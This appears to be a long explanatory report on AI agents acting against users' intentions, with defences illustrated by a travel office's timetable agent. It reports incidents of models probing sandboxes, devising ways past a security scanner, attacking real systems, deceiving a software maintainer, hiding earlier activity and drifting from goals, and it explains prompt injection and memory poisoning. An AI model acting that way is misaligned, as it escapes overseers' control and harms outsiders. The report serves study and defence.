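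In one run, the model found a faster way to train a small language model for a public contest. Its instructions were to post the result only to OpenAI's internal Slack channel, but it followed the contest's instructions to publish on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness and then published the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Nobody lost data and the contest gained a good idea, but OpenAI could no longer decide whether to publish.

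In another run, the model found that other systems had solved its problem, and it tried to obtain their private solutions. A security scanner blocked the attempt. The model then devised a way past the scanner and wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around it. OpenAI points out that each step could look acceptable on its own, so a control that approves actions one at a time may miss their combined effect.

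OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, after finding that its models got worse at this as runs went on.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

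The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

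OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It gave no numbers, and the model doesn't always repeat its earlier behavior in a replay. The account is good evidence that these failures happen, but weaker evidence that the changes fixed them.

### Counting the cases

The hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentioned at the start of the report, have a known number of runs, so incidents can be given as a rate. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on a task that required agents to find protected data in a simulated network. It gave them internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

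In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found that the actions caused no harm, but noted that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it. AISI staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

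The published counts show how unevenly the actions were spread across models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The nine runs provide less independent evidence than these shares suggest. One agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used, so some runs influenced others. All the runs also used variants of one hacking task.

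METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a more varied collection of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that asked to remain anonymous. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its scope and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that might have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught every case.

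The count of 44 cases doesn't measure how often such incidents happen, because METR included only the most interesting of its own cases after finding more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 21 cases come from Anthropic's published reports on its models, and that number may reflect how much Anthropic discloses rather than how badly its models behave. METR also can't rule out that companies missed or withheld much worse incidents.

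The Loss of Control Observatory, which is backed by the British government, counted far more incidents, with over 1,600 in 2026 by the end of the summer. It collects them from users' posts on X, according to Eastern Eye. The monthly total nearly doubled in July, but more people may also have been using agents, or posting about them after the summer's news. The observatory's main contribution is to show that such behaviour also occurs in ordinary work, mostly that of software developers.

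### Which explanations fit the cases

Some agents had an excuse because their tasks were impossible or seemed so, including those in AISI's runs with set-up errors. The excuse is even clearer for an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In January 2026 it accidentally put its own target out of reach during a hacking exercise and tried eight times to quit, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. It had no way to quit, and it went on to attack an outsider's machine. Builders should therefore always give agents a way to stop and report failure.

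But impossible tasks can't explain every case. Some of AISI's agents overstepped even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. OpenAI's long-running model had already finished its work on the contest and had an approved place to post the result when it overstepped.

Some of these actions reached real victims because the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic examined four incidents, including the one with Opus 4.6, in which its models broke into outside systems during exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. In July the company described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September. Further tests suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever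 way let them continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

One of those tests restarted Claude Mythos 5 partway through its run with clearer signs that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. AISI's case doesn't fit the misconfiguration explanation well either, because AISI had opened the connection on purpose.

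Unclear instructions explain more of the cases. None of Anthropic's four prompts stated which systems were in scope. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) describes another incident, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website, which marked the message as spam. Nothing had blocked the agent, and a simple rule against submitting forms might have been enough to stop it.

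Other agents ignored clear instructions. AISI said it hadn't specifically told its agents to avoid using the internet in this way. But OpenAI said both of its model's actions involved going online in ways the prompt prohibited, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*. The long-running model knowingly got around a scanner. An agent can also stop following a clear instruction during a long run, as OpenAI found, so a supervisor shouldn't assume that the instruction still guides the agent days later.

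Differences between models suggest that training affects whether they overstep a limit. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from a particular point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models in similar conditions. If the situation alone had caused the attacks, the rates should have been closer.

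Training can produce such behaviour if it rewards finished tasks without checking how the agent finished them. Suppose that an agent in training earns 1 for finishing and 0 for stopping at a refusal. If it finishes by crossing a limit, the grader notices with probability q and subtracts a penalty K. The expected reward for crossing is then

E = 1 − qK

and crossing pays whenever qK is below 1. A grader that notices one case in ten would need a penalty above 10 to make stopping the better choice. If an honest report of the refusal earned 0.8 instead of 0, a penalty above 2 would do. Developers can therefore reduce the temptation by rewarding a good report as well as by punishing the overstep.

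This explanation fits both the July 2026 Hugging Face breach and the many cases of cheating that METR has reported. In the breach, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes it, OpenAI agents left an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to do better on the test.

Direct evidence from training is more mixed. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training runs, but the rate didn't rise as training went on, and the company couldn't identify a single root cause. This doesn't rule out the rewards as a cause of overstepping, because Anthropic also found recklessness (a willingness to risk harm to finish the task), which a model could learn without its reasoning becoming more biased. Adding exercises that train good conduct reduced biased reasoning.

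Each of these explanations covers some of the cases, and several can apply at once. In AISI's most serious run, a persistent model had a hard task, an open connection and no monitor built to watch it as it worked.

### The dispute over "rogue" agents and their motives

Headlines often describe these agents as rogue, which suggests they have escaped human control to follow their own plans. Bruce Schneier (2026) uses the word in the title of *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* but prefers "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. Critics cited by the Associated Press blame security lapses at the companies. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* thinks the real story is about economics, geopolitics and governance.

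Critics of the word "rogue" have a good case. OpenAI ran the Medicare agent without the usual safeguards and took weeks to tell anyone. AISI switched off the filters and has since acknowledged that it should have reconsidered open internet access as models improved. Calling an agent "rogue" can make such decisions look like bad luck. It also implies aims that investigators haven't found. Anthropic saw no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight in its four incidents. The internal research model in one incident stopped attacking after identifying its target as real, although it continued in most replays.

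Still, an agent can be dangerous without a plan of its own. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) studied Mythos 5 further in simulated versions of the test. They found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. An agent may therefore answer all four questions in the workaround test correctly and cross the limit anyway, so the office can't rely on the agent to apply that test to itself.

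Whether agents could develop more lasting aims is a separate dispute. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks training favours short-term reward, because a model that gave up reward on its current task to serve a distant plan would score worse, and training would tend to remove that habit. If so, agents would overstep mainly to finish their current task. Nearly all the behaviour in the cases above fits this view, including that of the agents that tried to quit or announced what they were doing.

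Ajeya Cotra, who has written for years about how AI systems might escape human control, is more alarmed. She argued in 2022 that a model trained to earn reward on many kinds of task would learn to do whatever earns it, including deceiving its graders. If they punish only the misbehaviour they notice, the model may learn to hide it better instead of stopping. In the formula above, an agent can raise its expected reward by lowering q. A sufficiently capable model might eventually try to take control of the reward itself, so a model that wanted only reward could still be dangerous.

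Some of the evidence supports her argument. The agent in AISI's most serious case tried to make its earlier activity look harmless after someone questioned it in public. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outsider would see its answers. More than half of METR's cases involved some deception. But no agent on METR's list defeated its monitors, and hiding something to finish a task is not in itself evidence that an agent has a goal that lasts beyond the task.

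As with motives in general, behaviour in these cases can't settle which view is right. Shah's view would be hard to defend if agents repeatedly gave up immediate reward to gain an advantage in a later, unrelated task. Cotra's view would lose support if better models, trained under the same imperfect grading, became more honest even where they had reason to think nobody was watching.

Newer models seem to behave better. When Anthropic simulated one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether such progress comes from better training or from models recognising that they are being tested.

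METR wants independent researchers to investigate the worst incidents with enough access to answer such questions. According to The Decoder, they would run the models themselves, search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour, and ideally retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

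## Protecting the agent from misleading pages and corrupted notes

An agent can do harm even within its limits, because it acts on text that other people wrote and on notes it made from that text. Web access and persistent notes are riskier together than apart. A misleading page can spoil the task in which the agent reads it, but if the agent makes a note from the page, the error can also spoil every later task that retrieves the note.

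### From a page to a note to a later task

Suppose that in December the timetable agent looks for Hillside Buses' winter times and opens a page that local bus enthusiasts maintain. According to the page, Hillside has no Sunday buses. That was true during six weeks of roadworks in the autumn, but nobody has updated the page since. The agent therefore skips Hillside's separate Sunday file and writes a note: "Hillside doesn't run on Sundays." Because the harness loads this note in January, the agent skips the Sunday file again, even if the enthusiasts have corrected their page by then.

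If the page misleads the agent once, the expected number of spoilt tasks is

1 + wku

where w is the probability that the agent stores the error, k is the number of later tasks that retrieve the note before someone removes it, and u is the probability that the agent acts on it each time. If w and u are both 0.5 and the note lasts for 12 monthly runs, the page spoils four tasks on average instead of one. A safeguard can lower any of the three numbers.

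Someone can also cause such an error on purpose. One way is prompt injection, which means putting instructions to the model in a page it will read. This is possible because the model receives the office's request, the harness's rules and the page as one body of text, with no firm boundary between what it should obey and what it should only read. A taxi firm might use its website to ask automated visitors to recommend the firm under every timetable, and an agent that complied would put an advertisement in the office's folder.

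Memory poisoning occurs when false or hostile content enters the notes and affects later tasks. The content can be an instruction, like the taxi firm's, or a false claim about a competitor's Sunday buses. A filter that looks only for instructions would miss the claim. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a 2026 study, found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning. It also found that storing and retrieving notes readily, which helps agents with long tasks, gives hostile content more ways to reach them.

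Storing a claim can also remove the clues that would have made the agent doubt it. The agent reads the claim about Sundays in December next to the address of an amateur website, but in January it finds the claim among its own notes, next to the office's real preferences. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that filtering the current prompt can't repair this, because the harmful content is already in storage. A poisoned note may take effect long after an attacker plants it.

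### How often poisoned notes work

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 1,227 cases. In each case, false or hostile content reached the agent through a user's message, a tool's output or another agent. The agent later received an ordinary task for which that content mattered. The researchers also ran the same task without the planted content for comparison, and repeated everything five times.

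The agents answered correctly 94.4% of the time without planted content, but when it was present they gave the answer the attacker wanted 62.6% of the time. GPT-4o did so least often (54.7%) and GPT-5 most often (66.9%), so a more capable model wasn't necessarily safer.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded under several defences, averaged over the models. Some cases used one openly false record, some used several records that misled the agent only in combination, and some used a record that mattered only in particular situations.

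| Defence | All cases | One false record | Records that mislead together | Record for particular situations | Correct answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Ranking notes by source reliability | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Filtering out unusual notes | 43.4% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 94.0% |
| Consistency check before storing | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
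| Model as judge before storing | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Reliability, filter and consistency check combined | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

Checking records before storing them worked best overall, but some records become harmful only after they are stored. Taking source reliability into account helped most when the attack needed several records, probably because dropping one of them from the results was enough to make the attack fail. Each of these defences reduced ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. Another filter, which rejected improbable wording, did far more damage, cutting correct answers to 61.3% while still letting 58.6% of attacks succeed.

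Reviewers kept only cases in which the memory could plausibly store the content and a later task would reveal its effect, so these figures don't show how often an attack on a working agent would succeed. The test also used the same cases for every defence, so it doesn't show what would happen if attackers adapted to a particular defence.

Content from tools and other agents did more damage than content from users, and the timetable agent receives web pages through a tool. Notes that kept the incoming text whole were also more vulnerable than notes that broke it into separate facts. Original records are still worth keeping for repairs, but the harness shouldn't load their full text into every task.

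*Hidden in Memory*, another 2026 study, tried to plant false memories in commercial assistants. It succeeded in 24 of 25 cases with ChatGPT-5.4 and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 22 of 25 with Kimi K2.6. But the researchers had picked attacks that had already worked in their other tests, and a stored memory doesn't always affect a later task. When they measured the whole path from planting to effect, the success rate depended on how closely the later request matched the planted content:

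| Later request | Effect on answers | Effect on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 41% to 74% | 3% to 66% |
| Distant | 0% to 1% | 0% to 5% |

Precise retrieval therefore limits the damage from a false note. If the harness loads notes by operator, a false note about Hillside can't affect the other 19 timetables.

There is less evidence about attacks that begin with a web page. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much*, a 2026 paper on these attacks, an earlier demonstration worked only if the agent stored the same content hundreds of times. A memory system that removed duplicates would have prevented the attack.

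### Losing caution through ordinary experience

Notes can make an agent less safe even if nobody attacks it and every note comes from a harmless task. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a programming agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through SWE-bench Verified three times and write down strategies. Before it had these notes, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the notes in its context and the model's weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%. The share of requests it fulfilled rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and in the remaining 25% it neither refused nor succeeded.

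In another test, Shao and colleagues wrote memories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a shortcut had earned good ratings. Leading models then took the shortcut in more than 60% of the 40 cases, even though it hurt the customer or the company. They never did so without the memories.

The change can be sudden. A simulated customer service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had learned to link refunds with good ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers had jumped. This was a single example with an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, but it suggests that testing an agent only before launch isn't enough.

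*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind ExpeL) found a similar effect in seven models. The agents used Agent Workflow Memory to collect workflows from harmless tasks, then received harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of unsafe results for four of the models, before and after the agents collected the workflows.

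| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |

The rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and test. It also rose with ReasoningBank, where Zhao and colleagues tested whether longer prompts alone caused the increase. On BrowserART, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 51% with the lessons, but only to 38% with extra instructions of the same length, so most of the increase came from the content of the lessons.

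Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the content of the lessons, which describe how to carry out tasks but not when to stop. Loading more lessons made GPT-4o less safe. However, greater competence explains part of the rise in unsafe behavior. In 39% of the household cases where Claude became unsafe, the experience had mainly fixed a formatting problem that had kept it from finishing.

Storing refusals as well reduced unsafe results, but the agent then refused so often that it completed fewer harmless tasks. Shao and colleagues instead told their programming agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. For the timetable agent, a sensible compromise is to record each justified stop with the site and the reason. A note that one operator requires an account gives the agent an example of stopping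 without teaching it to avoid every page with a login button.

### Drifting from the assigned goal

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal during a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested it with agents that managed a simulated share portfolio. The instructions set either profit or low emissions as the goal, and no share served both. The agents then received simulated news and emails from coworkers that favoured the other goal but never ordered them to switch.

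The researchers compared each run with one without pressure. If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% with it, the drift score was 0.2. All four models, which dated from 2024, drifted to some degree. When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agents that profit was their only goal reduced drift significantly. With that prompt, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

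Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured drift from the agent's current investments:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

Here S is the money in shares that suit the goal, M is the money in shares that contradict it, and T is the total budget. The score is 0 if all the money is in shares that suit the goal and 1 if none is. Unlike the original score, it can return to 0 when an agent corrects itself. The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps under pressure.

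The models did worse when they took over from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, that had already drifted from the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted even further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the goal but had difficulty returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient. In some runs, agents invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited.

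In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the instructions midway and left the agent's own history in place. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The stock tests had only ten runs per condition, and an inherited history had quite a different effect in a simulated emergency room, so the rates may not carry over to other work.

Still, the results give the travel office reason to be careful when it changes the model or the instructions, because a new agent that reads its predecessor's full history may continue the same mistakes. A fresh context is safer, as it is after a failed run, and the office should check which old records still fit the goal.

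### Flattery that persists in notes

Language models often agree with users too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. In an ordinary chat, the direct effect ends with the conversation, but an agent that keeps notes can store the user's claim and rely on it weeks later.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,600 tasks, 16 models and two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. A user made a doubtful claim in one chat. The researchers then cleared the conversation and asked three neutral questions in a new chat, where the agent had only its notes. In one case, the user insisted that it is never right to throw things away. The agent saved this as a preference, and when later asked for a decluttering guide for a client, it advised the client to keep and catalogue everything.

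A separate model judged how far the later answers relied on the claim. The average failure rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't. The gap was still 28.4 points in comparisons between runs of the same task, which allow for the possibility that some claims are both easier to save and easier to believe. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, and in 25.0% the note omitted that the claim came from the user.

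Newer models did much better. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6 Sol. But across the newest models in four families, it was still 40.8% with a saved claim, compared with 16.8% without one.

A remembered belief can also make answers to factual questions worse. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2% when a user's mistaken belief preceded the question. They distinguish several ways to misuse a memory, such as treating a belief as evidence, applying a preference to the wrong task or following a preference the user has since changed. If a clerk remarks that nobody uses the night buses, the agent may record this as the clerk's opinion, but it shouldn't drop the night buses from the timetables.

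Mao and colleagues compared remedies using MiniMax-M3. When the later questions stayed on the same subject, the failure rate in Hermes-Agent was 36.3% without a remedy. It fell to 33.6% when the user retracted the claim in conversation, 30.3% when the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note, and 27.8% when the agent was told to treat all its notes as unverified. Strongly instructing the agent beforehand not to save such claims lowered the overall failure rate from 35.3% to 29.3%. The overall rates changed only modestly because MiniMax-M3 had saved the claim in just 22.8% of runs to begin with.

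### Safeguards and their costs

A good note includes its source and the limits on its use. The agent could have recorded the claim about Sundays like this:

- **Claim:** Hillside has no Sunday buses.
- **Source:** an enthusiasts' website, read on 4 December 2026; not confirmed by Hillside.
- **Use:** information about Hillside only, not an instruction.
- **Check again:** before the January run.
- **Origin:** December run, Hillside record.

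This note gives the agent a reason to look at Hillside's own site in January, where it would find the Sunday file. The harness should fill in the web address, date and run, since a model may leave them out. This takes little effort, but source information alone is weak protection, since reliability ranking produced only a small overall gain in *MemPoison*. Source information is more useful when a clerk discovers a bad page and needs to find every note that came from it.

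The harness can keep facts and instructions in separate files and let only authorised people edit the instructions. The taxi firm's request could then enter the notes only as something the agent read on a website. The drawback is that someone has to approve any useful procedure the agent finds online before it becomes a standing instruction. Separating the files doesn't keep false facts out of the notes, and a model may still follow text that the harness has labelled as information.

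Reviewing notes before storage has the best evidence of the measures here, but it requires an extra model call or a person's time. Review matters even more for code, which an agent may run many times. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in public software projects and tested whether models would turn the projects into tools. Qwen3-235B refused 7.3% of the time. When the prompt told it to assess the projects' safety first, it refused 69.0% of the time, so nearly a third still got through. A clerk can review 20 timetable notes a month, but an agent that writes many more may need a model to screen most of them and a person to check those that would change its behaviour.

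An expiry date reduces the number of later tasks that a bad note can affect. In the earlier calculation, limiting the note to three runs would lower the expected number of spoilt tasks from 4 to 1.75. But the agent also has to relearn things that were still true, especially seasonal ones. Checking an expired note against its source avoids some of this relearning, though it takes time and the source can still be wrong.

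Rollback means restoring the notes to an earlier state. When Gao and colleagues removed the planted content, between 89% and 96% of the corrupted answers became correct, depending on the type of attack. But they knew which records to remove, whereas the travel office would first have to trace them with its dated copies and logs. Restoring the whole file from early December would be simpler, but it would delete every good note added since then. Ding and colleagues found that research on agent memory concentrates on storing and retrieving information, and that rollback is the rarest capability.

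A builder can also limit the damage by not combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders in one agent. An agent that has all three could read a hostile page, follow its instructions and send private data to someone else. Removing either the private data or the way to communicate prevents this. Even a web search sends information out, because the query goes to another company.

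The timetable agent needs the web, so the office should keep customers' bookings away from it. A second agent, without web access, could answer customers using the bookings and a checked copy of the timetables. The two agents also need separate notes. If they shared a file, hostile text from a web page could reach the agent with the bookings, and customers' details could reach the agent that browses the web. This arrangement protects the bookings, but the office has to maintain a second system and run a check at each handover, and the timetables can still be wrong.

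## Deciding how much freedom of action to allow

The travel office keeps customers' bookings away from the agent that browses the web, which already limits that agent's freedom of action. The office still has to choose several other limits, and some can be stricter than others.

### Six separate settings

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an agent's agency, which depends largely on its tools, from its autonomy, the extent to which its developers designed it to work without a user. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. An agent's autonomy can also differ from task to task, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026).

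The travel office could therefore choose each setting on its own:

| Setting | Choice for the timetable agent | What a wider choice would risk |
|---|---|---|
| Systems it can reach | A search engine, public web pages, its own folder | Contact with private data |
| Read or write access | Reads the web, writes only to its folder | Changes to other people's systems |
| Spending | No payments, and a fixed budget for running the model | Losses the office can't recover |
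| Length of a run | 500 actions | More mistakes before anyone looks |
| Persistence of notes | Notes last until their expiry date, after a clerk has reviewed them | Errors that carry over to later months |
| Actions that need approval | Deleting files, contacting anyone | Messages nobody can take back |

The settings affect one another. If the agent can write only to its own folder, a longer run mostly adds files that a clerk can delete. If it can also send emails, a longer run may mean more messages to strangers. Read access needs limits too, because an agent can't undo having seen private pages, as the Medicare case showed.

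Some US banks now treat viewing account data differently from acting on an account. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that in October 2026 JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup refused to let outside agents log in to customers' accounts. Customers can still share data such as balances through approved services, which can't move money.

### Levels of autonomy and the evidence for each step

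Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user. The evidence thresholds in the last column are suggestions for the travel office, since the framework doesn't set any.

| Level and user's role | What the timetable agent would do | Evidence the office should want first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Find a page when a clerk asks for it | It finds the right pages in short trials |
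| 2. Collaborator | Share the list of operators with a clerk, who can take over at any time | It completes single operators correctly |
| 3. Consultant | Plan and carry out the run, asking the clerk for preferences | It completes whole runs on saved copies of the sites |
| 4. Approver | Work alone, stopping only for blockers and listed actions | It stops at planted logins and quotas, and its reports match the logs |
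| 5. Observer | Work with no input from the clerk, who can only read logs or shut it down | Its mistakes can't affect anyone outside a closed test |

Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these five levels and traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for the remote control of undersea machines.

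Researchers disagree about whether a more capable agent should have a higher level of autonomy. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues expect autonomy to rise as AI becomes more general, while Feng and colleagues treat it as a design choice, since a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step. Feng and colleagues' view is safer for developers to follow, because a model can get better at finishing tasks while getting worse at respecting limits.

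*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a scale that focuses on what an agent is allowed to cause. At A0 the agent observes, at A1 it proposes actions, at A2 it acts after approval, at A3 it acts alone within limits, and at A4 it passes some of its authority to other agents. The timetable agent could have A3 for saving files and A2 for contacting an operator. It doesn't need A4, which would require the office to supervise agents it hadn't set up.

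Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses the pass mark, a user approves or rejects its actions, then also gives advice, and helps more in each round until the agent passes. Its autonomy level depends on the least help it needs to pass. The procedure seems to measure mainly capability, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate from autonomy. It could also reward overstepping, since an agent that got past a login without asking might pass alone and earn level 5. The office therefore needs to count the times an agent correctly stops as well as the timetables it finishes.

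Feng and colleagues also suggest that an independent body could issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and surroundings, and the developer would have to renew it after a change. In a letter of 16 November 2026, British regulators similarly asked companies that offer personal agents to check later product changes against the rules as well as the original launch, according to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). The travel office should also repeat its tests when it changes the model or adds a tool.

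### What a small error rate means over a long run

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the agent's actions is unauthorised. This rate is only an illustration. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one unauthorised act in n actions is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1/10,000 and n = 5,000, this gives 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 39%. The timetable agent takes 500 actions a month, so it reaches 5,000 in ten months. The chance in any one month is 4.9%.

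The formula assumes that unauthorised acts are independent, meaning that one makes another neither more nor less likely, and that the risk is the same at every step. Neither assumption fits the known incidents well. An agent that has decided to get past a block may take many unauthorised steps in a row. If such acts always came in bursts of ten, at the same overall rate, a burst would start once in 100,000 actions and the chance of seeing any in 5,000 actions would fall to about 5%. The expected number of unauthorised acts would still be one half, but the harm would be concentrated in fewer, worse runs.

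Agents can also influence one another. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack and coordinated through a message board they had improvised. Because they coordinated, they can't be treated as 700 independent trials.

A clean record only limits how high an agent's rate of unauthorised actions could be. If an agent takes n independent actions and none is unauthorised, the office can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. After ten clean months, or about 5,000 actions, that limit is one in 1,667. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the office would need 30,000 clean actions, which would take five years, and it would have to be sure of noticing every violation.

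Testing how the agent responds when it is refused access is quicker. If it stops correctly at 300 planted logins and quotas, its failure rate by the same rule is below about 1% per refusal. With two real refusals a month, an agent with a 1% failure rate would still have a 21% chance of overstepping at least once in a year. The estimate also holds only if the agent behaves the same way when it recognises a planted obstacle, which isn't certain.

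Rates from tests with safeguards off need more care still. The share of deployed runs with an unauthorised act can be written as

r = o × v × (1 − b)

where o is the share of runs in which the agent meets a tempting obstacle, v is the probability that it tries to overstep there, and b is the share of those attempts that the safeguards stop. Suppose that every run in a test contains such an obstacle, the safeguards are off, and the agent oversteps 20% of the time. In deployment, if 5% of runs contain the obstacle and safeguards stop 90% of attempts, the rate is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1, or one run in 1,000.

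AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122 is therefore not an estimate of how often a timetable agent would overstep. The rate could be higher, because users may give an agent passwords or private data that the test didn't include. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 incidents in a million runs.

The same caution applies to raw counts. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, relayed an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm. The figure suggests a widespread problem, but we can't calculate an incident rate without the number of runs.

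### How approval fails in practice

If the timetable agent asked a clerk to approve all 500 of its monthly actions, and each answer took ten seconds, the clerk would spend about 83 minutes a month answering requests. If one action in 10,000 were unauthorised, the clerk would see one every 20 months on average. Few people would still be reading the requests closely by then. Feng and colleagues call this rubber stamping, and they warn that an agent with its own aims could exploit it by gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

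Asking the user for approval only before the agent deletes a file or contacts someone might produce five prompts a month, few enough for the user to read. The harness should determine which actions need approval, because an agent can misjudge which of its actions are consequential.

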